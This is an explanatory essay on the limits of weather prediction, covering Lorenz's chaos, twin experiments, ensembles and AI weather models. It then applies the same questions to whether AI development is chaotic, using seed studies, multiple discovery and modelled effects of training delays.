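The 1969 calculation had serious weaknesses. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for *p* = 5/3, which would not be expected in two-dimensional flow at those scales. The model also left out friction and the instability that creates large storms outside the tropics. Lorenz himself warned readers not to treat his numbers as final. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody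 knew whether the full equations of fluid flow have the property Lorenz described.

### Twin experiments with modern models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the twin experiments with far more detailed models. They used ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of 9 kilometres, to run ten 20-day forecasts from each of three days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large, which is probably smaller than any future observing system could achieve.

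With realistic uncertainty, the ten forecasts became as different as random weather maps after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of the uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days with realistic uncertainty and after 13 to 15 days with the reduced uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues concluded that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached 9 or 10 days ahead at the time, and could gain another three to five days before reaching a limit near two weeks.

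ECMWF's forecast for early January 2016 illustrates the loss of predictability. Parts of northern Europe were more than 5 degrees colder than normal, but the model, started 15 days earlier, did not predict the cold. A second run from an almost identical state predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where actual temperatures were normal or slightly high.

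The gains from better measurement also shrank roughly as Lorenz had predicted. Zhang and colleagues estimated that halving the initial error would add about two days. Under ordinary chaos, a tenfold reduction (3.3 halvings) would then add more than six days, but they found at most five. They described the growth of the error with a modified version of Lorenz's equation:

d*ε*/d*t* = (*aε* + *b*)(1 − *ε*)

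Here *ε* is the squared error as a share of its maximum, and *b* is the rate at which small-scale motions feed error into the large ones. If *b* is zero, a forecast that starts with no error stays perfect. If *b* is positive, the error reaches any given level *ε* within a finite time even from a perfect start:

*T* = (1/(*a* + *b*)) × ln((*aε* + *b*) / (*b*(1 − *ε*)))

With the values of *a* and *b* that fitted their runs, reducing the initial error far below a tenth of today's would add only hours or minutes. This part of the result comes from the equation, because they did not run the model with initial errors that small.

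They also tried an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. They had the resources for only one pair of ten-day runs, but the errors grew in much the same way. *Confronting the unpredictable*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, describes a similar experiment by the scientist Falko Judt. His forecasts began to deteriorate noticeably after six days and were no better than climate averages after 17.

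A twin experiment measures how fast two runs of the same model diverge. The result applies to the atmosphere only if the model gets the growth of errors right, and repeating the experiment with a second model is a weak check if both misrepresent the same small motions. Zhang and colleagues thought their two-week figure might be slightly too long, because better models would resolve more small-scale instabilities, but they could not rule out that it was too short. They also tested only six starting dates, though the runs from each date included many weather systems around the globe.

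Small disturbances, such as the flap of a butterfly's wings, may contribute less to the practical ten-day limit than the popular story suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in ensembles of forecasts for two winter storms, the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. Forecasters may therefore gain more from better measurements of the large-scale flow than from measuring ever smaller eddies, at least until they get much closer to the limit.

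### How ensembles and averages extend skill

Forecasters can also get more from the same observations by predicting a range of possible outcomes instead of just one. To do this they run an ensemble, a set of typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread between the forecasts shows how predictable the atmosphere is that day, which varies a good deal. According to Palmer, aid agencies now send supplies before a disaster if the share of forecasts that predict extreme weather passes a threshold they set in advance.

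Ensembles stay useful for longer than single forecasts because averaging the members removes the details on which they disagree, and with them most of the error that comes from getting those details wrong. Suppose a single forecast has realistic highs and lows and an anomaly correlation of *r* with the observed weather. Its average squared error is 2(1 − *r*) times that of climatology, so it does worse than climatology once *r* falls below 0.5. The average of a large, realistic ensemble has half that error, or 1 − *r* times that of climatology, so it does better than climatology until *r* reaches zero.

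In *Living with the butterfly effect*, Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015) measured how long this skill lasts. They compared a year of ECMWF's 51-member ensemble forecasts, from July 2012 to July 2013, with an ensemble of past weather for the same time of year. They scored both using an extension of the Brier score to quantities that can take many values. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the forecasts stopped being detectably better than the ensemble of past weather. For temperature about a kilometre and a half up in the Northern Hemisphere, the horizon was 23 days.

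The 23-day and 10-day figures come from different tests. The older test requires a correlation of 0.6, while the newer one counts any detectable advantage over climatology, so the figures don't show that ensembles more than doubled the range of useful forecasts. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that few users could benefit from so little skill. The 23-day figure is also consistent with the limit of about two weeks found by Zhang and colleagues, who were asking how long a single forecast could follow the actual weather.

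Skill lasts longer for averages and for large patterns, as the following results show.

| What is forecast | Horizon | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wind patterns smaller than 200 km | Under 3 days | Twins with a tenth of today's initial error |
| Wind patterns smaller than 1,000 km | Under 10 days | Same |
| Large highs and lows | About 10 days | Single forecast, correlation above 0.6 |
| Northern temperature at one moment, in 170 km detail | 23 days | Ensemble better than climatology |
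| The same, averaged over two days | 25 days | Same |
| The same, averaged over eight days | More than 28 days | Same |
| Monthly sea temperature in the El Niño region | Up to a year | Seasonal forecasts |

The first two rows are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last four are from Buizza and colleagues. The 23-day figure falls to 16.5 days in the Southern Hemisphere. Forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere keep their skill for longer in winter than in summer, perhaps because small, fast-growing storms are more active in summer.

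How far ahead the weather can be forecast depends on the quantity being forecast, the scale, the level of detail and the test used to judge the forecast, so there is no single limit. A forecast of whether it will rain on one farm may be useless beyond a few days, while a forecast of average temperatures four weeks ahead may still be of some use to a heating fuel trader.

### AI weather models and the dispute over two weeks

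AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over a few hours or a day. To forecast further ahead, they predict again from their own output. They now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, though in tests, forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather were useful for only 9.3 days. AI models run quickly and make it easy to calculate how each input affects the forecast, so researchers have used them to re-examine the two-week limit.

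Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used knowledge of later weather to adjust the starting states of forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. They made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, taking the initial starting states from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made those changes. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast. The final changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

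After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than the originals, and every one improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather instead of 14. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was statistically detectable after 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long. They argue that if fast-growing small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state on GraphCast's coarse grid should have led to a good forecast of the real weather a month later. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

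However, finding a good starting state with hindsight is much easier than predicting. Suppose someone adds a tiny random kick to the logistic map at every step. Nobody could then forecast its value 100 steps ahead, however precisely they measured the start. But a person with a full record of those 100 steps could work backwards and usually find a starting value from which the map without kicks stays close to the record throughout. An adjusted starting state for GraphCast may similarly make up for later disturbances that nobody could have foreseen.

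The result is also less striking because the 33-day figure is only one day past the 32 days of weather used in the fitting. When Vonich and Hakim fitted to 14 days, the error began to grow at an ordinary rate after day 14, and the advantage over the unadjusted forecasts disappeared near day 30. That is about 16 days after the fitting period ended, which is close to the conventional limit.

GraphCast is itself chaotic. In Vonich and Hakim's twin experiments, small differences between its forecasts doubled about once a day, so over 30 days an error would grow about a billionfold unless it levelled off first. Fitting longer periods required increasingly fine adjustments to the starting state, and they had to use 64-bit numbers to go much beyond 14 days. Even if the adjusted states are closer to the truth, forecasters may never measure the atmosphere precisely enough to find them in advance.

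As a partial check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a second model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, when its improvement peaked, its squared error was 21 per cent lower, compared with 62 per cent lower for GraphCast. (The 86 per cent figure is for ten days.) If the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5, both models should have benefited about equally. Pangu-Weather's smaller gain suggests that much of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults, although Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it could use only part of the adjusted data.

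Some of the adjustment looks like a real correction to ERA5. On average it strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each starting time, which forecasters could not have known.

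Another reason for caution is that AI models lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The small errors then grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer ensemble models also reproduce this growth poorly. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, because the small-scale errors in the other three were already near their maximum at the start.

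In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing error growth to coarse-grained training data. The ERA5 dataset leaves out most small, fast motions, and many AI models are trained on only one state every 6 or 24 hours. These models can learn the average effect of the missing motions on large weather systems without learning how errors in those motions grow.

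Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on different versions of its data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on the full data, small errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

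They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They ran each version on its own. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, and forecasts were useful for 2.0 days.

The artificial system provides better evidence because the researchers controlled exactly what data each network received. In the Pangu-Weather result, the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own mistakes have many more chances to build up, which could alone account for much of the lost skill. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the error growth "butterfly-like" but don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour version also produced too much small-scale variation, and its errors did not always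 grow fastest where it was raining, whereas errors in physics-based models do.

These experiments explain why AI models behave as they do, but they cannot show how long the atmosphere itself is predictable. They weaken the argument that slow error growth in an AI model means the limit of predictability is far off, since the slow growth may only reflect what the training data left out. They also show that a model can forecast large weather systems well for more than a week without representing small motions explicitly.

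Forecasters could refute the two-week limit by regularly predicting individual weather systems 20 days ahead without hindsight. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot yet find their adjusted starting states in real time. Until someone can, the lower bound on the range of single forecasts of day-to-day weather remains near ten days, and the best estimate of the upper bound remains two to three weeks.

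### Why climate can be projected

A climate projection describes how often different kinds of weather will occur. It leaves out the dates of individual storms, which chaos makes unpredictable. This answers a common objection, which teaching slides from Colorado State University put as a question: if scientists can't predict the weather, how can they hope to predict the climate?

In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is a prediction of how the climate will change over time from its present state, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is a prediction of how the long-run statistics would differ under different conditions, for example with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Predictions of the second kind don't depend on today's weather, so errors in measuring it don't affect them.

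The logistic map works the same way. Its value sometimes exceeds 0.99, at steps that nobody can predict far in advance. If the 4 in its rule, 4*x*(1 − *x*), becomes 3.9, the map still behaves chaotically, but no step can produce a value above 0.975. Someone who knows about the change can therefore predict that the value will stop exceeding 0.99, without measuring the current value. Extra carbon dioxide similarly changes the atmosphere's rules, by changing how much heat escapes to space.

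Predictions of the first kind depend on the present state, and averaging alone doesn't make them possible because, as Lorenz noted, an average of irregular weather is still irregular. These forecasts work when something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, influences the weather. If a warm patch of ocean lasts for months and makes some kinds of weather more likely, forecasters can predict that shift for as long as they can predict the patch. Ice sheets change even more slowly, and Lorenz thought a forecast of no new ice age within a century would almost certainly be right.

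Climate prediction has its own limits. Lorenz considered whether the same conditions could support two climates, such as a glacial and an interglacial one. If so, the statistics would depend on which climate the Earth was already in, and a model run might have to cover thousands of years to show both. Models can also get the effect of carbon dioxide wrong, because they use simplified formulas for processes too small to represent directly. Lorenz warned that a formula fitted to today's climate might fail in a very different one.

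Projections for a particular year also depend on future emissions. Lorenz noted that his example of doubled carbon dioxide would be a forecast of the coming century's climate only if someone also predicted the doubling. The doubling depends on how much fuel people burn, which no model of the atmosphere can calculate.

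## Whether the development of AI is chaotic

People decide which AI research to fund and when to release a model. If tiny causes can change these decisions and the effects keep growing, AI development may be chaotic in the same sense as the weather. Nobody seems to have tested it for all three signs of chaos: nearly identical starting points diverge steadily, better measurement improves forecasts only slowly, and errors level off. But there is evidence on parts of the question, and it is much stronger for forecasts of outcomes than for forecasts of levels or dates.

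### From neurons to companies

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues for chaos starting from the physics of the brain. Heat and quantum effects make the motion of atoms in the brain unpredictable in detail, and neurons can amplify small differences. In one group of connected guinea-pig neurons, small errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate an error could double a hundred times within a second, so it would reach its maximum almost at once. Nobody could predict a decision that depended on such a process, and if the person deciding ran an AI company, the decision might have far-reaching effects.

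Each step of this argument is uncertain. The same neurons can be chaotic in some conditions and regular in others. For example, the retina responds the same way to every flash of a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, and its response becomes chaotic only above about 15 flashes a second. Scientists disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos or just noise. For societies, AI Impacts gives little evidence of chaos beyond traffic flow, and it leaves historians to debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

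A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), explains that small differences average out only if the system is not chaotic at the scale of the average. For example, a manager can't predict the next word a researcher will type, but she can be fairly sure that the researcher will come to work on Monday. Chaos in brains therefore exposes AI development to small, unpredictable influences, but illness, accidents and the weather would do that anyway. Whether the effects grow depends on how companies, markets and research fields respond to them.

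### Songs, tweets and parallel histories

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that came close to rerunning history. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads.

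Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's market share differed more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The second time, they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more influential, and success became both more unequal and harder to predict. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

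Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent, because knowing more about the songs or the participants in general would not remove it. Someone who knew each person's tastes and order of arrival might have made better predictions, but no forecaster has that information about a market.

Music Lab shows that small early differences can decide which competitor wins, but the mechanism need not be chaos. A simple model called the Pólya urn produces much the same pattern. An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a fixed value, but before the first draw every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Once the urn holds *N* balls and a share *p* of them are red, the expected final share is *p*, with a standard deviation of

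√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1))

If the urn holds 60 red balls out of 100, the final share of red balls will probably be within 5 percentage points of 60 per cent. The first few draws permanently affect the share, so a forecaster who has seen them can predict the final result much better than one who has not. In a chaotic system, by contrast, information about the distant past becomes useless for prediction.

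Real markets fall between these two extremes. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up experiment, inverted the popularity counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false counts, but the very best eventually recovered. A false count is also a much larger disturbance than the chance order in which people visit a website.

Outside the laboratory, Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how often Twitter users would share a link (*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, 2016). They had data on 852 million tweets and used only information available before each tweet. Their best model explained 48 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.48), meaning its squared error was 48 per cent lower than if it had always guessed the average. How widely people had shared the same user's earlier tweets was almost as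 good a predictor as all the other information combined. Details about the content added very little.

Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining error was due to chance. They tested this in a simulated network of 7 million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of the starting conditions. This allowed much better predictions in some cases, but even small errors in estimating a product's quality substantially reduced their accuracy. Each simulated user passes a link on with some probability, so the unpredictability comes from randomness that the researchers put in.

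Averages were far easier to predict. In an earlier Twitter study they discuss, the model explained only about a third of the variation in audience between individual tweets. But when the researchers grouped tweets by predicted audience, each group's average predicted and actual audiences matched almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98).

Forecasts also become much better once a tweet has begun to spread or a film has had its opening weekend, because early success tends to continue. Similarly, it may be hard to predict which AI product will attract the most users before any of them launch, but much easier a few months later. The analogy is weaker for the race to build the most capable system, because computing power and money matter more than popularity, and some developers start with an advantage.

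### Training runs that differ only in their seed

AI research offers a closer equivalent of parallel worlds. A neural network begins training with random weights, and a number called the seed determines them. Researchers can therefore train the same design on the same data many times, changing only the seed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten versions of the small language model Pythia, each trained from a different random seed, at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models learned this at various points in training, and others never did. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

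Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As network size increased, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of networks that succeeded usually rose gradually.

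The researchers found similar groups when they partly reset a language model with 500 million parameters and retrained it 80 times. One group of models learned the format of a multiple-choice test, and the other scored close to zero. When they used a model three times as large, or put more test questions in the training data, the model learned the format in every run.

A developer that trains one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump in ability that is partly due to luck. The probability of success may still be predictable, much as the climate is predictable beyond the range of detailed weather forecasts. These results come from models far smaller than frontier models, and in both studies luck mattered less as models grew. Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of existing language models because training large ones from scratch many times would cost too much.

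Different seeds also give completely different starting points, so these studies don't test whether nearly identical starts diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) tested this by changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Training still led to very different final weights, which is the first sign of chaos. The trained networks disagreed about individual examples but had similar overall accuracy, so sensitivity in a network's weights need not make its general level of ability unpredictable.

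The all-or-nothing skills look more like tipping points than chaos, which would make a skill come and go. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, a model that had learned a skill did not lose it later in training. Developers can also test a finished model and train it further if it lacks a skill they want, so a bad seed may delay them and add some expense without lowering the level they eventually reach.

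### Whether totals and dates depend on small causes

Economists have looked for chaos in data such as output, the money supply and share prices. Barnett and Chen (1988) reported finding it in measures of the money supply in *The Aggregation-Theoretic Monetary Aggregates Are Chaotic and Have Strange Attractors*. Ramsey, Sayers and Rothman (1990) re-examined this and other claims in *The Statistical Properties of Dimension Calculations Using Small Data Sets*. They concluded that short records had biased the calculations, and found practically no evidence of simple chaos.

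In *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (1997), Barnett and colleagues sent ten simulated data series to experts in five tests without revealing which series were chaotic. The tests differed greatly in what they could detect, which helps explain why economists had disagreed about real data. AI Impacts adds that traders in financial markets would exploit any pattern that chaos theory revealed, thereby removing it.

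Failing to find chaos in a short record is weak evidence that there is none. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani's formula requires a record thousands of times as long as the system's typical timescale, even for a simple chaotic system. A century of quarterly economic figures has only 400 entries. The record of AI progress is even shorter, and its trend is so strong that hardly any past state resembles the present one.

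Simultaneous discovery is better evidence that totals don't depend on small causes. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so if Bell had fallen ill that year, somebody would still have patented a telephone at about the same time. In AI, several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, in the 1970s and 1980s.

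But multiple discoveries can also happen by chance. Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), compared scientists to 1,000 people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, exactly two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, and exactly three do in 61. The sociologist Robert Merton compiled a list of 264 real multiple discoveries, of which 179 were double and 51 triple, close to the numbers in Price's model. In the same model, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. So even if multiple discoveries are common, many possible discoveries might go unmade for a time.

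The number of apples missed falls quickly as more people search. With three people for every apple, about 5 per cent would be missed. AI research is a crowded field, so it may depend less on any one researcher than most of the science on Merton's list did.

The leading developers have also stayed close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If small accidents had large and growing effects on capability, one would expect companies with different staff and plans to drift further apart.

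However, these companies are not independent. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and copy successful products, which would keep their progress similar even if its overall course were sensitive to small causes. AI Impacts describes networks of neurons that behave chaotically but in sync. An observer who saw only this synchrony might wrongly conclude that the neurons were predictable.

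Close competition can make it easier to forecast when a milestone will be reached but harder to forecast who will reach it first. Suppose five equally advanced developers are racing towards a milestone, and their arrival dates are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of three months. The date of the first arrival then has a standard deviation of only two months, because when one developer is late another is likely to be early. But each developer has only a 20 per cent chance of being first.

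Suppose an accident delays one of the five developers by six weeks. The expected date of the first arrival becomes about six days later, and that developer's chance of being first falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. These effects come from chance and a close race, without any chaos. Anything that delayed all five developers at once, such as a shortage of chips, would push the expected date back by the full length of the delay.

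### The modelled effect of a training delay

Anthropic made a real delay of this length in late 2026. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

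That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the original delay. It would barely matter to a forecast of a date that is uncertain by years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three days of growth would change a forecast of its level by about 2 per cent.

In the model, the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused, so six weeks without pretraining sets the company back by much less than six weeks. Much of the shrinkage may therefore happen at the start, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how a disturbance fades over time. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

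Repeated delays add up. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long these rules would delay superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a much larger change, a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

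| Change | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
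| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Larger disturbances have larger effects in these estimates. Making the wait 4.3 times longer, 60 days instead of 14, makes the delay to superintelligence 3.4 times longer. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a tiny disturbance and a moderate one eventually produce differences of about the same size, because these grow until they level off.

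The model could hardly have produced chaos, though. The December 2025 version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), uses the same formulas throughout to link computing power, automated coding and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). Better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. Such equations, in which being ahead helps a project stay ahead, tend to produce growth without the folding that chaos needs.

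To represent uncertainty, the modellers run the formulas many times with different parameter values, some based on data and others on intuition. This version assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. It leaves out the automation of chip design and production, as well as individual researchers, boardroom disputes and accidents. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore an estimate of a delay's effect if progress follows smooth formulas, an assumption the model doesn't test.

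It is also not an estimate of who will be first. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where rivals are only a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right because a delay that barely changes the date can change the order in which developers arrive, as in the example of the five developers.

The contest between countries may depend less on such delays. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. If hardware and spending together multiply computing power by 3.75 a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, a ninefold gap equals about 20 months of growth, which is much longer than six weeks. The advantage could still disappear for larger reasons, including failed export controls, which Parrack considers.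 But a forecaster can probably be more confident about which country will lead than about which American company will.

### How fast political forecasts lose skill

There is a longer record of forecasts of outcomes in world politics than in AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the experts' accuracy in that study fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. They attribute such limits to the "butterfly dynamics" of nonlinear systems.

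A later study suggests that how far ahead people can forecast depends heavily on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The predictions concerned which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, both of which seldom change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

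One possible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a border can change suddenly when a government collapses. Specialists could then forecast nuclear programmes from slow-changing evidence, as seasonal forecasters do with ocean temperatures, but would have little such evidence for borders. For AI, data centres and power contracts may provide similar evidence, since developers must plan them well before they can use them, but a dispute that splits a company's leadership gives much less warning.

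A decline in forecast accuracy with lead time is not enough to show chaos. Accuracy also declines in the random-walk model of technology costs, and when forecasters extrapolate a badly estimated trend. To support Tetlock and Gardner's explanation, researchers would have to show that tiny differences in starting conditions grow and that better information about those conditions extends the range of political forecasts only slowly, but neither study tested this.

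### Attractors and lock-in

A small cause can also have a large and permanent effect without continuing chaos. In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom suggested that the future may contain a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values that a superintelligence might plausibly have. Each track leads to a lasting end state, which he called an attractor. Once the world is on a track, a superintelligence would be powerful enough to keep it there until it reaches that state.

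If this is right, the future is sensitive to minor events only for a time. Before the world settles onto a track, a minor event might decide which one it takes, as at a tipping point. Afterwards, the same event would change nothing important. A forecaster in the early period could offer only probabilities, but one in the later period might predict the world's general direction for centuries. This is the reverse of weather forecasting, where the distant future is always harder to predict in detail than the near future.

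How much better information helps in the early period depends on the shape of the boundary between tracks. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983), in *Final State Sensitivity*, studied systems that settle into one of several end states. They considered the share *f* of starting points for which a measurement error of size *ε* leaves the end state in doubt, and found that

*f* ∝ *ε*^*α*

For a ball on a ridge between two valleys, *α* is 1, and measuring ten times more accurately removes 90 per cent of the doubtful cases. In some systems the regions that lead to different end states are finely interwoven, and *α* is much smaller. If *α* is 0.1, the same improvement in accuracy removes only about 21 per cent. Systems with interwoven regions typically behave chaotically for a while before they settle, so chaos and lock-in can occur together.

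Nobody knows which type AI development resembles, or whether it has such boundaries at all. Bostrom's argument requires that one set of values comes to dominate and that its holders can prevent later change. If many AI systems with different aims keep competing, there may never be a lasting outcome. Alternatively, all the leading developers might give their systems similar values, perhaps because the same laws or customers require it. The winner of the race would still be hard to predict but would matter little to the long-term outcome.

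The case that small events could change the outcome is strongest if the race is close, the rivals would use their power differently and the first to build transformative AI could keep its lead. A delay of a few weeks might then change the distant future, even if it hardly affected when transformative AI arrived. But six weeks of delay at a major company is far larger than the flap of a butterfly's wings. For a truly tiny cause to lead to Bostrom's tracks, something would also have to amplify it to that size, such as a decision that could easily have gone the other way.

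### What a single history can show

Salganik and colleagues built eight worlds because in reality we observe only one history. We therefore can't directly test AI development as a whole for the first sign of chaos, which would require a second history from a nearly identical start. We can't test for the third sign either, because AI capability keeps growing instead of returning to earlier states, so it has no climatology at which errors could level off.

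We can learn little about the effects of a change to the real world, even if we make it deliberately. Nobody will observe how AI would have progressed if Anthropic had begun pretraining in November 2026, and a difference of two or three days would be far too small to detect among the other influences on the date.

Smaller parts of AI development happen many times, so researchers can compare the results. They can train models from many random seeds, compare rival companies that attempt the same thing, and study many product launches. These comparisons can show whether small differences grow within one part of the process, but they can't establish that the effects spread to the rest. For example, if a model fails to learn a skill, its developer may retrain it, so the failure may have little effect on later development.

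Simulations could supply the alternative histories that we can't observe, as twin experiments do for weather. A useful simulation would need separate companies, each with its own staff, money and computing power, as well as investors and governments that react to what the companies do. Researchers could start many runs that differ only in one small event, such as a hiring decision, and record how far they diverge in the level of capability, the date of a milestone and which company leads. A model that contains only industry totals can't do this because it lacks the necessary detail, much as AI weather models trained on coarse data miss the rapid growth of small errors.

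The results of a simulation of AI development would depend on the modellers' assumptions about how people and institutions respond. Meteorologists can check their models against new weather every day, but this simulation could be checked against only one short history. Researchers could start it from the conditions of 2012 or 2020 and see whether real events fell within the range of the runs. Passing this test would not prove the model right, because many different models could pass. Researchers would learn more from a failure, particularly if runs with nearly identical starting conditions agreed closely and were all wrong.

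## Uncertain growth rates, wrong models and human choices

Chaos magnifies errors in the starting state, but a forecast can go badly wrong even without chaos or any such error. The equation may have a slightly wrong constant or leave something out, or people may read the forecast and act on it. The first problem appears even in a model with only one unknown constant.

### A minimal model of AI improving AI

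Let *I* be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, with *I* = 1 today and time in years. Suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as AI improves. If *r* is above 1, the rate rises, so growth is hyperbolic and the equation reaches infinity after 1/(*r* − 1) years.

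| | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 2 years | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Level after 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| Level after 10 years | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |
| Years to reach 10 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
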